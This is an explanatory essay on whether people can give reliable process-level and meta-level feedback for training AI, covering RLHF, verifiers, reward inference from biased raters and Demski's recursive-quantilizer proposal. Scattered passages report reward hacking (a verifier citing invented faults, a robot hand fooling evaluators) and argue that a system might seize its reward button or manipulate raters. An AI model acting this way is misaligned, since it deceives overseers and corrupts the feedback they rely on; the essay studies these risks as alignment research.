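# Can people give reliable feedback on reasoning about reasoning?

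## What is judged, and at what level

Companies train AI chatbots and similar systems partly on human judgements. People pick the better of two answers from a model, or mark an answer right or wrong, and a training procedure then adjusts the model towards the answers they favoured. Some researchers want people to also judge how the model reached its answers, how it should interpret their judgements, and even how it should learn to interpret them. Whether people can do this well concerns human judgement as much as machines, and psychologists and AI researchers have studied parts of the question under different names.

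The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", one such model in Lambert's book names George W. Bush and then goes on to Jeb Bush, John McCain and the Gregorian calendar. So developers first train the model on sample questions with good answers, until it replies to what people ask. Next, raters choose between two answers to the same prompt, and developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer by how well people would be likely to receive it. In the last step, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model's parameters to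 make high-scoring text more likely. The raters never see most of these answers. The reward model scores them in the raters' place, so if it learned the wrong lesson from their choices, the mistake affects every score.

Developers now supplement RLHF with automatic checks where a program can verify the answer, as in much of mathematics, and AI models make many of the judgements that people used to make. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that people are still essential for deciding what counts as correct in the hardest work.

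### Results and reasoning

A rater who writes "this answer is wrong" gives object-level feedback, a judgement of the output itself. Process-level feedback is a judgement of how the model reached the output. The two judgements can differ because a bad method can produce a good answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) start from this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They note that a model rewarded for correct final answers can reach them through flawed logic or lucky errors, and that models trained this way still often write invalid proofs.

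Process-level feedback has become practical because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can mark this text, called a reasoning trace, line by line. An outcome reward model learns only from labels on the final answer, so it misses reasoning errors that don't change the answer. A process reward model learns from a label on each step, typically −1 for an incorrect step, 0 for a neutral one and 1 for a correct one. As Lambert points out, each label concerns only its own step, so a series of correct steps can still fail to make useful progress.

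*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists expert annotation, automatic labelling and mixtures of the two as sources of step labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the central challenge as getting reliable step labels without having people label every step. One automatic method has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counts how often the final answer is correct, so all the evidence for the step's label comes from final answers.

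### How judgements stack

The other distinction is how many levels of judgement are involved. Suppose a tenant writes a letter to the landlord, complaining for a page about a broken boiler and requesting a repair by Friday in the last lines. The tenant asks a model to make the letter half as long, and the model keeps the first half and drops the rest. The instruction literally allows this, but the tenant evidently wanted a shorter letter that still requested the repair.

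- **Level 0** is the output, here the half-letter.
- **Level 1** judges the output: "This is no good, the request for a repair has gone."
- **Level 2** judges level-1 judgements, or how to read them: "When I mark down a shortened letter, don't conclude that I want long ones. Look at whether the letter still does what I wrote it to do."
- **Level 3** does the same for level 2: "When I tell you how to read my marks, assume I'm thinking only of the kind of document in front of us, unless I say otherwise."

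Feedback at level 2 or above is meta-level feedback. The tenant's level 2 remark is also interpretive feedback, because it tells the system how to read other remarks. Feedback at each level can be read literally or by its evident meaning. Read literally, a low mark for a short letter could mean that the tenant wants more words. The level 2 advice, read just as literally, would apply either only to letters or to every document the tenant will ever send.

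Suppose the tenant opens the model's reasoning trace and finds that it counted six paragraphs and kept three. "You should have asked what the letter was for before cutting anything" is process-level feedback, but it is still level 1 because it judges a piece of editing, which is not itself a judgement. The complaint "you took me too literally" is also level 1. It is about interpretation, but the model misread an instruction, not a judgement. If the model had misread the tenant's low mark, the complaint would be level 2.

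Process-level feedback becomes meta-level when the process being judged is itself an evaluation. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the score mathematicians gave the same proof. The verifier could therefore earn full reward by scoring a bad proof correctly but citing faults that did not exist. So the mathematicians also graded the verifier's analyses on whether the faults were real and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, a meta-verifier, on those grades and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same, though these grades came from the same meta-verifier used to train the verifier.

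Both checks on the verifier are level 2, since both judge a judgement. Comparing its score with the mathematicians' tests only the verdict, while grading its list of faults tests the reasoning. Feedback at any level can therefore be about a result or about the reasoning behind it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports the same gap between verdict and reasoning in AI judges that write a critique before they choose between two answers. They often choose correctly based on an invalid critique, whereas a wrong choice almost always comes with a flawed one. A wrong verdict is therefore good evidence of bad judging, much stronger than the evidence a right verdict gives of good judging.

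A single text can also contain more than one level. Shao and colleagues had their proof-writing model assess its own proof, and weighted the proof at 0.76 and the assessment at 0.24 in the reward. Reasoning traces often contain similar self-checks, and a rater who marks one as mistaken is judging at level 2. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on training Nvidia's Nemotron models for olympiad mathematics, also has a model examine each fault in a verifier's report to produce training examples.

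Developers already give guidance above level 1, though they don't use these terms. Lambert describes the instructions for raters as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. These instructions are at level 2 because they tell people how to make level-1 judgements. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, is also level-2 guidance when people grade answers by it. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, includes level-3 guidance, which is guidance on how to read guidance. It says that the preamble should help to settle cases where it is unclear how to apply the document.

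### Other ways of counting

Psychologists who study metacognition, the judging of one's own thinking, number the levels of judgement differently. In *Common computations for metacognition and meta-metacognition*, Zheng, Recht and Rahnev (2023) showed people two squares of dots for 0.3 seconds and asked which held more. The answer was the Type-1 judgement. Participants then reported high or low confidence in it (Type 2), and then how sure they were of that confidence rating (Type 3). After reporting high confidence, they had to say whether they knew the answer for certain or just had a strong feeling, and after reporting low confidence, whether they had no idea at all or at least an inkling. This wording comes close to asking for a finer grade of confidence, so it may not draw out a separate judgement.

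In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) have people critique other people's work at successive levels. One person answers a question, a second compares two such answers in a critique, a third compares two such critiques, and so on. The answers include their working, so even the first critique can be about reasoning.

| Level | The tenant's letter | Confidence experiments | Critique experiments | Proof checking |
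|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The shortened letter | Type 1: which square has more dots | Response | Proof |
| 1 | "The request has gone" | Type 2: confidence in that answer | Critique | Verification |
| 2 | How to read that complaint | Type 3: certainty about the confidence | Critique of critique | Meta-verification |
| 3 | How to read that advice | Type 4: confidence in the Type-3 judgement | Third-order critique | (none) |

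The same ordinal can refer to different levels. Psychologists count the first answer as an order, so their third-order judgement is level 2, while a third-order critique is level 3. Wen and colleagues also have every critic answer the original question, and they score that answer. Someone who does well at level 2 in their experiments is therefore right about the question, but not necessarily about the critiques.

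### What "reliable" could mean

The lowest standard is to do better than chance. Recht, Jovanovic and colleagues, in *Confidence at the limits of human nested cognition*, found that people meet it in a simple visual task up to the fourth order, which is level 3. However, a rule of thumb may be enough to meet it. According to *Knowing that you know that you know?*, people can pick out their better confidence ratings more often than chance by favouring the extreme ones, with no real insight into which ratings were good.

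"Reliable" often means that different judges agree, and how much they agree depends heavily on what they judge. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters each compared 400 pairs of items of dementia-care dialogue and reached a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of raters checked model responses against a written rubric and agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. The nine raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. These are different statistics on different tasks, and all of them concern level-1 judgements. Raters can also agree because they share a bias, such as favouring long answers, so agreement doesn't guarantee that their judgements are correct.

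Confidence is a separate matter. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry*, a review of 83 studies, distinguishes discrimination, where people are more confident when right than when wrong, from calibration, where their average confidence matches their average performance. Someone who claims 70% confidence in every judgement and is right 70% of the time is well calibrated on average, but their confidence doesn't help separate their good judgements from their bad ones. A system that weighted feedback by raters' stated confidence would need them to have both discrimination and calibration.

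Wen and colleagues ask that a judgement at a higher level beat what the same effort would produce at a lower one. A critique of critiques draws on two answers and two critiques. Counting each piece of work as one unit, they estimate the total at about five times the effort of a single answer, so the fair comparison is a majority vote among five independent answers, or among as many critiques as the same effort would produce. If the vote does as well, the extra level has added nothing. They also compare the higher-level critic with a simple count of all the verdicts below it, to check whether the critic merely followed the majority.

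Interpretive feedback has to pass a harder test because it is advice, and advice has to hold in cases its giver did not have in mind. Anthropic acknowledges this problem when it explains why it gives Claude reasons as well as rules, which can be "applied poorly in unanticipated situations". The tenant's advice works for letters, but if the tenant next wants a shorter tenancy agreement, a model that keeps the purpose and trims the wording could do real damage, because a contract's effect depends on its exact wording. The advice would still fail here even if many raters had endorsed it with well-calibrated confidence about letters.

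The alignment researcher Abram Demski has proposed AI systems that learn from human feedback at every level. Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, has doubted that people can give such feedback, because in the abstract they often miss what a concrete case would make obvious. Demski acknowledges in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021) that people can give explicit feedback at only a limited number of levels, so a system would have to apply what it learns at one level to the others. The question is whether human judgements at level 2 and above are good enough to train on, in which of these senses, and how many levels up they remain good enough. Much may depend on the task, since checking whether a listed fault exists is very different from saying in advance how a system should interpret all one's future remarks.

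## Why feedback has to be interpreted

A rating depends on what the rater wants, what they noticed, how carefully they compared the answers and how they understood the question, and you can't tell from the rating alone how much each of these contributed. Any method that learns from human judgements therefore has to assume something about how people arrive at them, even if nobody has written the assumption down. Level-2 feedback would be unnecessary if every rating had a single meaning, because a developer could then learn the raters' values by collecting enough ratings.

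### Noisy choices

The most common assumption is the Boltzmann model, in which people usually choose what they value more but sometimes slip. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to cover many kinds of feedback, from comparing two answers to switching off a robot. The probability that someone chooses an option is proportional to e^(βr), where r is the option's reward, a number for how much the person values it, and β is how reliably they choose by value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost never slip. For a choice between answers A and B, the model gives

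P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time. Since 1/(1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, β times the gap in reward must be about 1. The gap could be 1 if β is 1, or 0.5 if β is 2, so the raters' choices alone don't show how much more they value A.

A wrong guess about β can do harm because people judge some things more reliably than others. If a single β held for every judgement, a wrong guess would scale all the gaps equally without changing their order. But suppose raters prefer short letters to long ones 73% of the time, and legally accurate letters to mistaken ones equally often. They can see length at a glance, so β is 2 there, but they often have to guess about the law, so β is 1. Brevity is then worth 0.5 to them and legal accuracy 1, so they would want the long, accurate letter over the short, mistaken one. A developer who assumes the same β for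 both would call it a tie, and collecting more ratings of these two kinds would give the same result. A rater could correct the mistake by saying "I'm sure about length, but I often guess about the law", which is interpretive feedback.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* that earlier work often left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. They found that overestimating β does much more damage than underestimating it. At β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives a rater a 27% chance of mistakenly picking an answer worth 1 less than the other. At β = 5 the chance is only 0.7%, so a learner that assumes β = 5 will treat such a mistake as strong evidence against the rater's true values.

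Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by giving people a goal and checking how well their feedback served it. The estimate relied on information from outside the feedback, since the experimenters already knew the goal. In a test with seven people who steered through a simulated grid with slippery controls, the estimate improved what a learner could infer from their steering. It made little difference for comparisons, where they made few mistakes. In simulations, the method also helped with short-sighted demonstrators but not with over-optimistic ones, whose mistakes all go in the same direction and don't look like random noise.

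### Goals and errors

Systematic mistakes raise a harder problem, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) set out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which contains the person's goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

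A rater who always picks the longer answer might value length and choose perfectly, or value accuracy and mistake length for a sign of it. The rater might also value nothing and pick the longer answer out of habit, or hate long answers and reliably choose what they like least. All four explanations predict the same choices, so observing more choices can't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general case. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour, so every reward function remains possible.

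Scientists often face several theories that fit the data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair, and compare the sensible account of a person with some absurd ones:

- The person has no goals, and the planner simply contains the behaviour.
- The person's only goal is to do whatever they in fact do, and they achieve it perfectly.
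- The person has the opposite of the sensible goals, and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever goals it receives.

The "no goals" and "do whatever they do" accounts need hardly any information beyond the behaviour itself, so they are about as short as any account can be. A sensible account also has to specify the person's biases, such as how much an irrelevant number sways their idea of a fair price, and how much more it does so for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the sensible account longer, but they present this as a conjecture. Even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from what they want to avoid, because two minus signs turn the sensible account into its opposite, and the two have almost the same length in any reasonable programming language.

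They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about people's goals or rationality that it can't get from observation. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

Asking the rater doesn't solve the problem, because the answer is more behaviour and the same proof applies to it. A rater who says "Discount my ratings of long answers" could have insight into their own bias, or could want to seem discerning. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that subjects in one experiment changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Level-2 feedback can still help a great deal, but only if the system starts by assuming that such remarks are mostly honest and informed. That assumption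 may also need correcting, which leads to the regress of levels that Demski's proposal tries to handle.

The theorem rules out learning with no assumptions but leaves open how much a learner can do with weak ones. Rohin Shah, who later questioned Demski's proposal, tested this with Gundotra and colleagues in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). Their motivating example is a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month before the deadline and still misses it. A system that models the student as rational might conclude that the student enjoys losing sleep over deadlines, a mistake it would avoid if it accounted for people's tendency to underestimate how long work takes.

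In one experiment, simulated people with various biases moved around a grid where some squares carried rewards or penalties. A neural network learned how these simulated people planned, then inferred the rewards from their movements. The score was the share of the maximum reward that could be collected by acting on the inferred rewards.

| What the learner assumed | Average share of maximum reward |
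|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67% |
| People follow the Boltzmann model | 80% |
| People are close to perfect, but may have biases to learn | About 86% |
| The true rewards in 7,000 example tasks | 90% |
| None of these | Under 3% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the learner failed almost completely when it had no known rewards and did not start by assuming the person was competent. Both successful versions also assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. The tenant's advice raised the same difficulty, because it worked for letters and failed for contracts.

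The neural network was also only an approximate planner. With a simulated person who had no biases, it recovered about 87% of the reward, against 98% for an exact planner. For the time being, Shah and colleagues recommend combining what a system can learn from data with what researchers already know about human biases. They tested no real people, so the experiment supports only the claim that a system can partly learn biases if it has a reasonable starting point.

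### What the evaluator believed

People who know what they want and judge well can still give bad feedback if they are wrong about what happened. In an early experiment at OpenAI, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the ball and the camera, and evaluators approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such approval as a judgment of what the evaluator believed the robot did. The approval then counts as evidence that people like grasping, rather than that they like a hand in front of a ball.

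In one model, an evaluator cares about certain features of behaviour and gives each a value. The true worth of a behaviour is the total value of the features it has, while the evaluator's score is the total value of the features they believe it has. Given those beliefs, a system can work out the values from the scores and apply them to the features the behaviour actually has.

One of their examples concerns computer code, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a programmer values working code at 2 and a security hole at −5. The programmer reviews a program that works but has a hole, misses the hole, and gives the program a 2. A system that detects the hole and takes the score at face value will infer that holes don't make a program worse. A system that models the programmer's beliefs will treat the score as a judgement of the working code only, and will learn nothing about holes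 from it. If the programmer then notices a hole in another working program and gives that program −3, the second system can infer the −5 and apply it to the first program.

An evaluator can therefore misread some cases without ruining the inference. Roughly, Lang and Forré require the evaluator's beliefs to vary enough across all the cases to determine the value of every feature that matters. If the programmer never notices any security hole, the scores contain no information about the value of holes, and the inferred value could even be positive.

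It is hard to know what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré suggest prompting an AI model to read each case as a typical evaluator would, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model, on the theory that it would miss the same things the evaluator did. They have tested neither idea. Evaluators could also report their beliefs themselves. A report such as "I approved because I thought it had the ball" is a fairly undemanding form of interpretive feedback, since it concerns one concrete case and somebody can check it against the recording.

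### Feedback as a message

People who give feedback usually know that someone will act on it, and they choose their words accordingly. In *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*, John Wentworth proposes that an AI system should therefore start from a "communication prior", the assumption that someone picked a message to get a meaning across.

Wentworth explains it with a guessing game. In a slight variant of that game, Alice has a red triangle, a red circle or a blue square, and can tell Bob only "it's red", "it's a circle" or "it's blue". She says "it's red". Taken literally, this leaves the triangle and the circle equally likely. But if Alice had the circle, she would have said "it's a circle", because that would have told Bob for certain. Bob can therefore conclude that she has the triangle. Formally, he multiplies the literal probability of each object given the message by the probability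 that Alice would have chosen this message if she had that object, then rescales the results to add up to 1. He can then repeat the step, assuming that Alice foresaw this reasoning.

The tenant's request for a letter half as long works the same way. The first half of the letter would literally satisfy it, but a tenant who wanted that could easily have said "delete the second half", so the fact that they didn't suggests they wanted something else. Jeon and colleagues get a similar result from the Boltzmann model by treating an instruction as a choice among possible instructions. A robot told "do not go into the water" could comply by standing still, but someone who wanted that would have said so. They also apply the idea to the type of feedback a person chooses. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it, which suggests that correction would not have been enough.

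Wentworth hopes that such a system would only need to start out roughly right. It could treat even its own code as a message from its developers, and so recover from small errors by working out what they had meant to write. But Wentworth concedes that the idea solves almost none of the core problems by itself. The system still needs a good model of how people choose their words, and real people don't think through as many layers of implication as Alice does. Alice and Bob could also agree on many other codes that would work equally well, so assuming that she is communicating isn't enough to determine which code she is using.

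A system can also read too much into feedback. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares "literal" people, who just pursue a goal, with "pedagogic" people, who act to teach the goal to an observer. Suppose a robot watches someone walk along a pavement beside a lawn. A person who is free to use the lawn and only wants to get home might take either route, so the walk is weak evidence about whether walking on the lawn is allowed. But a person trying to teach the robot would have crossed the lawn if that were allowed, so a robot that assumes it is being taught will conclude that the lawn is off limits.

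Milli and Dragan prove that an observer who mistakes a literal person for a teacher never learns more, and can learn less, than one who mistakes a teacher for a literal person. A teacher adapts to an observer who expects literal behaviour, so that observer learns at least as much from a teacher as from a literal person. That observer also learns at least as much from a literal person as any other observer would. The proof extends to higher levels, where people anticipate how the observer will interpret them and the observer anticipates that in turn, so assuming one layer too many is the more dangerous mistake at every level.

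Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who had moved through a coloured grid, some just to earn points and others also to show a learner which colours were safe. The literal reading was more accurate for the first group, as expected. It was also slightly more accurate for the people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. They found some evidence that this is because people vary in how much they teach, and the variation reduces the accuracy of the more elaborate reading more. This is a reason to keep interpretation shallow until there is evidence that people mean more. It doesn't justify the model that cut the tenant's letter in half, because "literal" here describes people who pursue their goals directly, and the tenant's goal included the repair.

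### When a second judge helps

All these methods need information that the original feedback doesn't contain. One way to get it is to have a second person evaluate the first person's judgement. Whether this helps depends on how often the second judge corrects a wrong verdict compared with how often they overturn a right one.

Suppose the first judge is right with probability p. The second judge reverses wrong verdicts with probability s and leaves right ones alone with probability t. The final verdict is right if the first was right and survived, or was wrong and got reversed:

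accuracy = pt + (1 − p)s

Suppose a second judge corrects 60% of a first judge's wrong verdicts (s = 0.6) and keeps 90% of the right ones (t = 0.9). If the first judge's accuracy, p, is 0.80, the second judge raises it to 0.84. If p is 0.95, the second judge lowers it to 0.885, because there are few errors to correct and many right verdicts to overturn. Setting the final accuracy equal to p gives a break-even point of s/(1 − t + s), or about 0.857 here, above which the second judge makes the results worse.

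*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) defines the same two rates for language models that revise their own answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, apply the formula repeatedly, which also describes a stack of equally good judges who each review the verdict below:

| First judge | After the second | After the third | After the fourth | Limit |
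|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.852 | 0.856 | 0.857 |
| 0.95 | 0.885 | 0.866 | 0.860 | 0.857 |

Both stacks approach the same limit, which depends only on s and t, so after a few levels the quality of the first judge hardly matters. If t is 1, meaning no reviewer overturns a right verdict, accuracy rises towards 100% even when each reviewer catches few errors. When the first judge is already good, t matters far more than s. At p = 0.95, raising t by one percentage point improves accuracy as much as raising s by 19 points.

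If judging gets harder at higher levels, as Shah suspects, adding levels can start to reduce accuracy sooner. For example, if the first judge's accuracy is 0.80 and the second raises it to 0.84, adding a third with s = 0.4 and t = 0.85 lowers it to 0.778, below the first judge's accuracy alone. Evidence that people judge well at one level therefore doesn't justify adding the next.

Sending only some verdicts to a second judge can help. Suppose the judge who is right 95% of the time marks a tenth of the verdicts as doubtful, and is right on 60% of those. If the second judge reviews only the doubtful ones, with the same s and t as before, accuracy on them rises to 78% and overall accuracy rises to 96.8%. Reviewing everything would have reduced overall accuracy to 88.5%. With these values of s and t, reviewing the doubtful verdicts raises accuracy only if the first judge is right on fewer than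 about 85.7% of them. The first judge therefore has to doubt a larger share of the wrong verdicts than of the right ones. Psychologists look for this same ability, which they call discrimination, in confidence ratings.

The formula is exact for a single review if s and t come from the first judge's own verdicts. Using the same rates for a different first judge, or for every level of a stack, assumes independence, meaning that a reviewer's chance of catching an error doesn't depend on the kind of error or on who has already missed it. Yang and colleagues found that constant rates predicted the accuracy of language models well over five rounds of self-correction, across eight models and eight sets of questions. But the model was given only its latest answer in each round, and human reviewers often share training, instructions and blind spots.

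Shared blind spots can turn a predicted gain into a loss. Suppose half of the first judge's errors are obvious and every reviewer catches them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer catches only a fifth. The average s is still 0.6, and the second judge still raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84, but the original errors that remain are all subtle. If the third judge catches a fifth of those, corrects 0.6 of the second judge's new mistakes and has the same t of 0.9, accuracy falls to 0.82 instead of rising to 0.852 as the constant-rate formula predicts.

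Errors in interpretive feedback are even less independent, because one remark can change thousands of verdicts at once. A reviewer with t = 0.9 who checks 1,000 correct verdicts one at a time will make about 100 of them wrong, and if those errors are scattered at random, a reward model can largely average them out. A rule such as "discount my ratings of long answers" that has a 90% chance of being sound will usually introduce no errors. But if the rule is wrong, it can distort every rating of a long answer in the same direction, and the reward model will learn the distortion as if it were a preference.

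## The proposal for feedback at every level, and the objection to it

Any assumption about how to interpret feedback may need correcting, and the correction needs interpreting too. Demski proposes building a system that people can correct at any level, instead of looking for a last level where the corrections end. *Learning Normativity* (2020) sets out this proposal, using "normativity" for roughly what people mean by "should". Demski later gathered the post with nine related ones in the series *Pointing at Normativity*.

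Demski's main example is how children learn a language. The adults around a child make mistakes, can't state all the rules of grammar and sometimes give wrong corrections. The child learns correct usage anyway, and may end up speaking better than the adults. No single source defines correct usage, but each provides a lot of information about it.

### The argument

Demski's first premise is that any feedback, whether a label, a rule or a demonstration, could be mistaken, so a system must be able to learn from feedback without treating it as certain. A rater who tells the system that a picture is 90% likely to show a cat needs to have the right figure. It is easier to give only the strength of the evidence, for instance that it favours "cat" over "dog" by nine to one. A system that started at 50% for "cat" would then move to 90%, while one that started at 10% would move to 50%. Either system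 could still treat the feedback as mistaken later.

This handles weak feedback, but not feedback that doesn't mean what it seems to. People who call an idea "weird" often mean that it is unusual, but sometimes that it is bad. Someone who claims not to understand a plan may be refusing to endorse it. Demski therefore wants reinterpretable feedback, whose meaning the system can revise as it learns more. The system might learn that a rater is careless just before lunch and give those ratings less weight. If it drops "fruit" and "vegetable" as poor categories, it should still keep what it learned from thousands of labels that used them.

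If the meaning of feedback can change, developers can't fix in advance what formula training should optimise. Demski's second premise is that they couldn't specify the right formula at any level anyway. They could write down what people value, but Demski expects anything they write to go wrong once a system optimises it hard. They could instead have the system learn people's values, but they would have to specify how it should learn, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this requires assumptions about people. The system could learn those assumptions too. Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, had described one way to Demski, though with some suspicion, in which people would watch others trying to do things and label the values behind the behaviour. But developers would then have to specify how the system should learn from the labels.

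Demski thinks each step back still helps, because people can give useful, if imperfect, feedback at every level. But the steps never end, and no system can learn infinitely many levels separately, so one learner would have to cover them all and carry lessons from each to the others. Demski's example is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, which is a good starting rule at almost every level.

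The third premise is that judging outputs can't remove some faults. Suppose a system gets its reward when someone presses a button. The theory that best predicts the reward is that it comes from the button, and a system that believes this has a reason to seize the button. The developers want it to believe that the reward stands for something they value, but that theory predicts the reward slightly less well because the person at the button makes mistakes. Similarly, a system that believes people's values are whatever their feedback indicates will treat approval it got by manipulating them as no worse than any other approval. Process-level feedback could mark believing such theories as a bad way to think.

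When a reader asked whether this was an established result, Demski had found nothing to cite and offered the reasoning above, so it is an argument rather than a theorem. The argument is fairly strong, because a rater can punish only the attempts to seize the button that the rater notices, and the punishment is equally consistent with "don't do this" and "don't let anyone see this."

Demski's last premise concerns the part of a system that receives process-level feedback. In a simple case, one component writes answers, and a second receives criticism of the first one's reasoning and adjusts it. If the second component has learned to distort the criticism, nobody can correct it, because the criticism can only change the first. A third component that oversees the second would have the same problem. Demski concludes that people need whole-process feedback, which can correct every part of the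 system that adapts, including the part that receives feedback.

The system must also generalise from such feedback, and standard probability theory doesn't ensure that it will. Suppose it has five hypotheses about what people want and gives each 20%. Two of them assume that only approval matters. If a person rules out one of these two, the remaining four rise to 25% each, including the other one with the bad assumption. To do better, the system needs an idea of what makes a hypothesis bad, and people need a way to correct that idea too.

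Demski admits that serious obstacles would remain even if a system met all these requirements. People can't criticise reasoning they can't read, so they might have to teach from very simple examples and hope the lessons carry over to the hard ones. A system that starts out with bad aims and is free to reinterpret feedback could distort any feedback it gets. Even testing a dangerous hypothesis may mean running it as a program, which could do harm however unlikely the system thinks the hypothesis is.

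### Recursive quantilizers

Demski sketched a system built from quantilizers to show that the requirements were not impossible. A quantilizer is a method of choosing for someone who doesn't fully trust their own scoring of the options. It takes options from a source unlikely to produce catastrophic ones, scores them, and picks one at random from a chosen top-scoring fraction.

If one in 1,000 plans from the trusted source would cause a catastrophe, and that plan scores highest, a system that always takes the best-scoring plan will choose it. A quantilizer set to 10% picks at random from the top 100, so it has a 1% chance of choosing that plan. In general, if the source produces catastrophic plans with probability c and the quantilizer keeps the top fraction q, the risk of catastrophe is at most c/q.

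A quantilizer needs a trusted source, a scoring method and a fraction, and Demski proposes choosing these by quantilizing too. Each candidate system contains an answer to the user's problem along with its own scoring method, trusted source and fraction. To produce a new candidate, the procedure draws three existing ones at random, takes the scoring method from one, the source from another and the fraction from the third, and quantilizes. It repeats this until another round would not change the mix of candidates. The mix then stands in for an infinite stack of levels. People can object to an answer, to a way of scoring answers or to a way of choosing scoring methods, and every objection counts as evidence about which candidates the procedure should have started from.

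Demski says this first version fails two of the requirements. Feedback isn't reinterpretable, because somebody has to translate each remark into a change in the starting candidates, and that translation stays fixed even if the system later gets better at understanding people. The version also fails the requirement for whole-process feedback, because harmful candidates in the starting mix could select successors that look harmless but contain subtle flaws, and then disappear from the mix. People could remove the harmful candidates at the start, but the system would learn nothing general from this, since no earlier selection had produced them.

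Demski's second version tries to fix both problems. People supply a simple scoring rule, which might just count their explicit marks and ignore anything they write in plain language. The rule selects a first generation of systems, and each generation then judges and selects the next. Later generations are supposed to understand people better and to reinterpret all the feedback with that understanding. Demski wants the system to always stay responsive to people's feedback, but also to be free to decide that they meant something quite different from what they said. The simple rule is meant to secure the first of these competing goals, and the later generations the second.

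Demski nevertheless came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point, because the guarantee weakens with every round. With a fraction of 10%, the bound on the risk grows tenfold each time, so a bound of 1% after the first round becomes 10% after the second and 100% after the third, when it no longer guarantees anything. The problem is less severe if each generation is better at spotting danger. One repair discussed under the post would require each new system to carry at most half the risk of the last, so if the first carried 1%, the total would never exceed 2% (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on). But the older systems would be estimating the risk, and a single bad estimate could lead to catastrophe.

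Errors can also spread. In the second version, each new system comes from two existing ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the first generation are sound and that a new system is sound only if both of its sources were. The share of sound systems then falls to 81%, 66% and 43% over the next three generations. The process can improve only if the systems are already good enough to catch and correct the mistakes they inherit. One reader of the first post doubted that the scheme would gain much unless the starting point was already safe in quite a strong sense.

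### Shah's objection

Shah, introduced on the podcast *TalkRL* as the editor and main contributor of the Alignment Newsletter, posted a draft review for it under both posts. It seemed to Shah that the scheme relied quite strongly on people giving good process-level feedback at arbitrarily high levels. Shah wasn't sure they could, because people who are thinking in meta-level terms "often fail to think of important considerations" which they would spot at once in a concrete example. Shah thought this could be a significant barrier, but that it was hard to tell without more concrete examples of the feedback.

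The objection is mainly about what comes to people's minds, not the number of levels, so it could apply as early as level 2. The tenant whose advice about letters failed for contracts would probably protest immediately on seeing a tenancy agreement with half its wording gone. If that is typical, people's general advice will be worse than their reactions to specific cases, and a system that lets the advice override the reactions will get worse. Shah gave no data, though, and "often" could cover a wide range of frequencies.

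Demski had raised much the same worry in 2018, in the post that introduced recursive quantilization, and called it the most salient concern about the idea. At the lowest level, people would judge plans. One level up, they would judge whether the scoring correctly handles every plan in a collection, and above that they would judge collections of such collections. To judge a collection, people would have to look at typical and unusual members, be convinced that these were representative, and check that the program producing them wasn't pursuing some aim of its own. Demski thought that people would struggle with this "at even slightly high meta levels" without a massive advance in tools for seeing inside AI systems.

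In the discussion that followed, one commenter doubted that good feedback existed at the higher levels. People can give high-level advice about a particular case, but the commenter wasn't sure it would carry over to other cases. But the commenter also expected the higher levels to have fewer concepts, which would make those concepts easier to learn once someone could supply good or even noisy feedback.

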